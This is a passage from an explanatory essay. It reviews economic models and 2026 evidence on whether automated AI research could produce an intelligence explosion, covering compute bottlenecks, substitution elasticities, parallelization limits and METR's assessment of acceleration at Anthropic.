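So the theorem rules out something that hardly anyone in the field expected. It is more useful for showing that an explosion depends on how short the rounds can get. In Solomonoff's example, a minimum of one year instead of three months would leave progress only twice as fast as before automation, which is not an explosion. The equation without rounds therefore can't be used to determine whether an explosion would happen.

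Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some generations are already very short, since an AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the improvements will probably soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

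Forethought is more hopeful that companies could keep shortening the rounds. If software made training thirty times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish a two-month run in a third of the time and the rest to train a larger system. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. This is plausible for the first few rounds, which would be enough for a large speed-up. A singularity would require the process to continue forever, which is much less plausible.

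Ord suggests that if generation times have a minimum, an explosion might go through several phases. At first people do all the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it slows as the technology approaches a limit. Someone who measured only the second phase might think that progress would become infinite.

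That makes early measurements hard to interpret. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the usual version of Jones's equation, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that other equations fit the same observations without ever producing one. More generally, no finite set of measurements can prove whether a singularity is coming, because later growth can always offset earlier growth. Measurements of r are still evidence, but Ord recommends also tracking how long each round takes and how quickly that is changing. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report this.

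### More researchers or more intelligent ones

These models describe growth in efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence. As A rises in the equation, a company can run more automated researchers, but each is only as able as the first. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, which could write passable sentences but not much more. An infinite number of copies of it would probably have little effect on the world.

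The models don't necessarily exaggerate what could happen, because they start from an AI that can already do research as well as a person, and millions of those would be far more useful than millions of copies of GPT-2. Automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought larger gains, so Ord treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound on what they could achieve. But we can't infer from that bound how intelligent their successors would become, and many of the arguments about catastrophe depend on that.

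To include intelligence in the model, economists would need to know how much more research a more intelligent system can do. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. Software that doubles this efficiency, and so produces a better AI on the same chips, therefore counts the same as doubling the workforce. They call this potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher can solve problems that a thousand average ones can't, this assumption understates the value of greater intelligence. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency in the past, which would mean that research has produced less intelligence than the estimates of r suggest. Ho and Whitfill don't know which effect is larger.

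The data also don't match the model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation it takes to *run* an AI, while existing estimates of r are based on how much it takes to *train* one. Efficiency has been improving quickly in both, but nobody has shown that research produces the same returns in each.

Even a singularity in a measure of ability might be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, but the percentage of those tasks it gets right only rises to 100. The system might still be poor at tasks outside the set, and a different system might do the tasks in the set with much less computation.

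Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress may accelerate first in a narrow range of work whose results a computer can quickly check, such as making algorithms more efficient. Such a system might rapidly improve its own code without getting better at running a company or treating patients. The acceleration might also stop early if AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computation, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient.

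## Could computing power and slow experiments stop the acceleration?

Jones's equation includes researchers but not the computers they use to test their ideas, which matter a great deal in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the final training of its products used 10%.

Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large test runs a month, and nobody can tell whether an idea works without one. A hundred human researchers may already have more than ten good ideas a month. A million automated researchers would have far more, and would probably choose the best ten more carefully, but the company could still test only ten. The pace of progress would rise as the choices got better and then level off.

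The automated researchers also need chips to run on, and a chip that runs a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how large that share is. A company could take chips away from its customers instead, but it can only make that switch once. Researchers raised this trade-off in ten of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted.

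### How far researchers can replace computers

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. A high σ means that the company can easily substitute compute for researchers, or researchers for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with a standard formula, whose result takes the place of L in Jones's equation:

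research output = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human or automated), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, so γ is ½, and K and L both start at 1. Compute then stays fixed while labour grows.

If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, and the formula simplifies to 2L/(L + 1). A hundred times as much labour then raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of additional labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so a hundred times as much labour raises output tenfold.

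| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whether an explosion can sustain itself on fixed chips depends mainly on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r, 1.9, would fall just short of 2.

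If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, research output has a ceiling when computing power is fixed, no matter how much labor is added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

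The ceiling might still be high enough for a large burst of progress. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the weight on compute. If that weight were a tenth, unlimited labour would multiply research output by ten. Ho and Whitfill assumed that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending. If the weight were two-thirds, unlimited labour would raise output by only half.

### Opposite answers from the same data

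Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so they could look at how much more of it the companies used per employee.

The simpler model counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, automated researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips quite easily.

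Their other model assumes that researchers learn from experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so it replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments the company can afford. Computation got cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

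The two models differ in their assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, better software doesn't relieve the shortage of computing power. A given experiment needs less computing power, but the frontier models improve in the same proportion, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as final training that year, which is a large discrepancy even if the categories don't match exactly. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. Whitfill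 and Wu warn that if it changed a lot, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because their method treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 and 0.89 are on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether research output has a ceiling. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely.

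Cunningham and colleagues suggest better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. That survey would be cheap, but managers who can judge the effect of doubling their staff may not know what a thousandfold increase would do.

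### Whether small experiments are good enough

Automated researchers would need fewer large runs if they could learn the same things from small ones. If a test a thousandth of the size were equally informative, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power of one large run. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, a fixed advantage of this kind gives research a single boost but leaves the ceiling in place. To keep raising the ceiling, the automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

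*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is cautiously encouraging about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, appear even in very small models if researchers tune them carefully. Researchers can already use small experiments, with care, to compare model designs. But these experiments predict large-scale outcomes only to a limited extent, and they are least useful for research on training data.

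Most public demonstrations of automated AI research also avoid the problem by using small models. According to *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), these are typically about the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). An agent can try something, fail and try again at little cost. With a model of 30 billion parameters, a single attempt can take several weeks on expensive chips, which makes this trial and error prohibitive.

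Some improvements may not work at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mostly in ever larger runs, an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips would stall once the runs stopped growing. However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If no new chips were coming, automated researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

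*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that research agents given much more powerful chips for the same tasks did not consistently produce better papers, and their average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Compute doesn't seem to have been the bottleneck for these agents, which were bad at designing experiments even with better chips. The result tells us little about agents that design experiments well, which are the ones that would run short of compute.

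AI companies could check how often the method that won a small test also won at full size, and whether this has become less common as their models have grown. A low success rate would make the near-frontier model more believable, and so would support a hard limit on a software-driven explosion. If the rate were high, that would suggest a shortage of chips will mostly slow the explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. That seems right, but if they could raise progress to at most two or three times its present pace, their effect would be far from negligible without being an explosion.

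### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Research that is 90% automated can speed up at most tenfold, but the limit rises to a hundredfold at 99% automation and a thousandfold at 99.9%. Hard-to-automate tasks would therefore stop an explosion only if some of them stayed hard to automate. Otherwise they would delay it, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly AI learned to do them.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out how fast that has to be. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Both have to rise quickly. If only efficiency rises, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but people delay the rest. If only capability rises, AI takes over more tasks, but a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across all of them.

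Much like r, the return on each kind of progress must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and mostly historical. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that hard-to-automate tasks are less of an obstacle than people often think.

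But the calculation assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Choosing between two research directions might take an experienced scientist five minutes and still be beyond an AI that can program for days. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how progress in one field can speed up progress in others. Suppose that a 10% improvement in software raises the rate of progress in software by 8%, and a 10% improvement in chips raises the rate of progress in chips by 7%. Neither field can accelerate by itself, because a 10% improvement would have to raise its rate of progress by more than 10%. Now suppose that each improvement also raises the other field's rate by 4%. When both technologies improve by 10%, software progress speeds up by 12% and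 chip progress by 11%, so both accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This process involves more of the economy than a software-driven explosion, and six years is much slower than the most alarming scenarios. So a bottleneck in software alone might only delay the acceleration until other industries caught up.

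Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. The company published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings, and outsiders can't tell from the totals which tasks are hard to automate. If the company regularly published the full list, outsiders could see whether the same few categories were still left to people each year.

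### Research that can't be split up

Even if chips were unlimited and AI could do every task, there would still be a limit on how many researchers could usefully work at the same time. Two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery, whereas a factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods by repeating the same process.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat this several times.

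Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and good software for coordinating AI agents lets more of them work on the same project. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models are right.
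- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the others know and read their experiment logs without any training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are much less varied today.

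Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related experiment that METR has already run. An agent found cheap improvements to NanoGPT's training at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This was a single run, and it tested the effect of spending more on an agent rather than using more agents. Still, if newer agents level off in the same way, adding millions more of them would produce little further progress.

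### Training runs that take months

A training run is also hard to split up, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. According to Trammell, more chips let a company do more runs at once, but shortening a run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

If every new system needs a three-month training run, and the runs must happen one after another, a company can complete four a year. To fit ten years of progress at today's pace into one year, each run would have to deliver two and a half years' worth. The automated researchers would have three months to find and test those improvements before the next run starts, mostly in smaller experiments. Long training runs are therefore a much bigger obstacle if small experiments are unreliable.

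Training time would probably delay an explosion and limit its top speed but not prevent it, since growth could remain very fast even if each round had a minimum length. The effect of training time depends partly on how much companies can improve a model between main training runs. Companies could publish how much of their progress comes from these improvements. They could also publish the length of each round, which Ord recommends tracking. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much training time, compute, data and hard-to-automate tasks are slowing them down.

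### Fields where feedback is slow

A shortage of training data would hold AI back most in fields such as biology, where experiments are slow. AI might then become superhuman at writing training code well before it became superhuman at developing drugs.

Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, including better filtering of web text and better exercises for later training. Anson Ho and colleagues suggested in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they already have, so a data shortage would matter less. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering gives a one-time boost, but that companies can keep producing new exercises, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

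If Millidge is right, the shortage of compute becomes more serious as well, since data research is where small experiments are least reliable.

In slow fields, then, the need for data could delay rapid progress by years or keep AI's abilities lower than they would otherwise be. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the gap might close suddenly. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. To judge how serious the data problem is, outsiders could check whether gains in software efficiency improve AI's performance in biology as much as in programming. Companies could also publish what they spend on data, which outsiders know very little about.

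### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI research is to an acceleration that would continue without more researchers or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

If better software raises the score as much as extra training compute does, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, so the acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the total research effort. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

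They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which is roughly a gain of 9% per point compounded over 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their productivity. Research also needs compute, so quadrupling the staff's productivity would less than quadruple research output. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%.

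However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has been rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last eight would have raised productivity by 13%.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. With the other figures unchanged, an r of 0.8 would raise the threshold to about 19%, while an r of 2.1 would lower it to about 7%, which is less than the estimated gain. Published measurements are consistent with either value. So the calculation is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun when Opus 4.8 was new, and it doesn't show how much further AI has to improve.

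A company could measure the gain per point much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which the company gives some researchers a more capable model than others and compares how much they achieve. They also want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

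## What measurements inside AI companies show

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on what Anthropic's staff believed about their own productivity to estimate how close AI research was to a self-sustaining acceleration. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published other figures from inside their laboratories, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks. Nearly all of these figures rose steeply during the year, but most measure the work that goes into research, such as code and experiments, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the models improve.

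### Code, agents and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. That number had previously stayed constant for four years.

Anthropic also tests how well its models do research. In one test, a model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold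 figure.

In a harder test, agents worked on the open AI safety question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

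Claude is weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and their choice left room for improvement, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

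OpenAI measured how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

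Running time overstates what agents accomplish, because eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. How often people have to step in is a more useful measure. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

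### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

An eightfold increase in the code an engineer merges may overstate the increase in useful work, because the agent might write long-winded code or do jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic would never have given anyone four years for the job, Claude did not save it four years of research. Someone also has to check the extra code, and Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck.

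Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies, and every economic model he used predicted that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is in doubt, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

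Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the 4x answer would mean if taken literally. AI would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and time spent thinking. Redwood, an AI safety group, considered this very unlikely.

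An earlier Anthropic survey had more basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

By October, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher figures. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how fast the models are improving, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

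### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR could compare what the staff said with the company's own records. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

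Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That wording leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which excludes a good deal of research because its results can't be graded.

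The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

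The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its 95% interval suggests. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. The result also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks. METR said most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. At the low end of that range, there would be hardly any acceleration.

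METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with other companies' models could be misleading. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the increase may just be a recovery. But METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump because of scores from newer, unreleased models.

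A combination of the two is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The data fit quite well with a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The exercise was informal and used few data points, but it shows how much the answer depends on the shape one fits. A jump due to a larger model would be a single gain, while the steeper trend afterwards is closer to what the explosion hypothesis predicts.

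### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

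If total progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI by itself made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be 1.24 if total progress were 1.3 times as fast, and 2.6 if it were 3 times as fast. METR's published evidence is compatible with both 1.24, which would make AI a useful productivity tool, and 2.6, which would be quite new in the history of research.

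Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The missing pages don't necessarily contain proof. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. But the redactions affect the question that divides the two sides most, which is whether bottlenecks will limit further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI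 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR had a good answer to the problems of scarce chips and slow experiments.

Anthropic had given the public a more cautious account in August. Its risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The report also warned that its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might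 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) interprets METR's published findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's comparison doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it uses the average rate over a period that included a slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate.

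### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If better software and more training compute used to contribute 50 units of progress each, and compute still contributes 50, software has to contribute 150 to bring the total to 200. That is three times its earlier contribution. If software used to supply two-thirds of the total, its contribution has to grow to 2.5 times what it was.

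Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, so research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. With compute fixed, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. She also considers a somewhat smaller software speed-up, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days of work done each day.

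Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation is very sensitive to the weight given to labour. If software progress has tripled, changing that weight from a half to two-thirds means researchers need to be only about 5 times as productive, while changing it to one-third means they need to be 27 times as productive. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

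The finding is modest evidence against the strictest version of the view that a shortage of compute will stop the acceleration. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour can at most double research output, so software progress could not have tripled unless Anthropic had also sharply increased the compute it uses for experiments or AI had made each experiment more useful. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from compute for experiments, and the redacted data might well settle whether the finding counts against the bottleneck.

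### Longer tasks and harder ones

METR also tests publicly available models from the outside. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The doubling time used to be about seven months. At the new rate, with no further acceleration, public models would reach a full month of work, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

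Any single estimate of a time horizon this long is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. METR then had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

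The new tests included work that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show that models lag on such work, not necessarily that they will stay poor at it. Still, designing good evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and an automated laboratory would have to do it well.

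Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested whether AI capabilities in general had accelerated. Three of its measures showed an acceleration, and all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed none, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived and could easily have missed a change. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a speed-up limited to checkable work could still help AI accelerate its own development. But it would be a much weaker reason to expect superhuman ability at everything else.

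### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, because he wanted companies to use it to compare themselves and to set shared safety standards. Loss stays useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark, since it has no fixed list of questions that a model could eventually answer perfectly.

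The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

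This pattern has a more ordinary explanation than an intelligence explosion, although it looks like what one would expect at the start of one. The pseudonymous gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The line bends at about the time of a model known as Spud, in March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, and used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

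If gw is right, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, because OpenAI will use up its backlog of old ideas and spare computing power. If AI is finding new ways to train models, the fast decline should continue after that. The record covers less than a year since the bend, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

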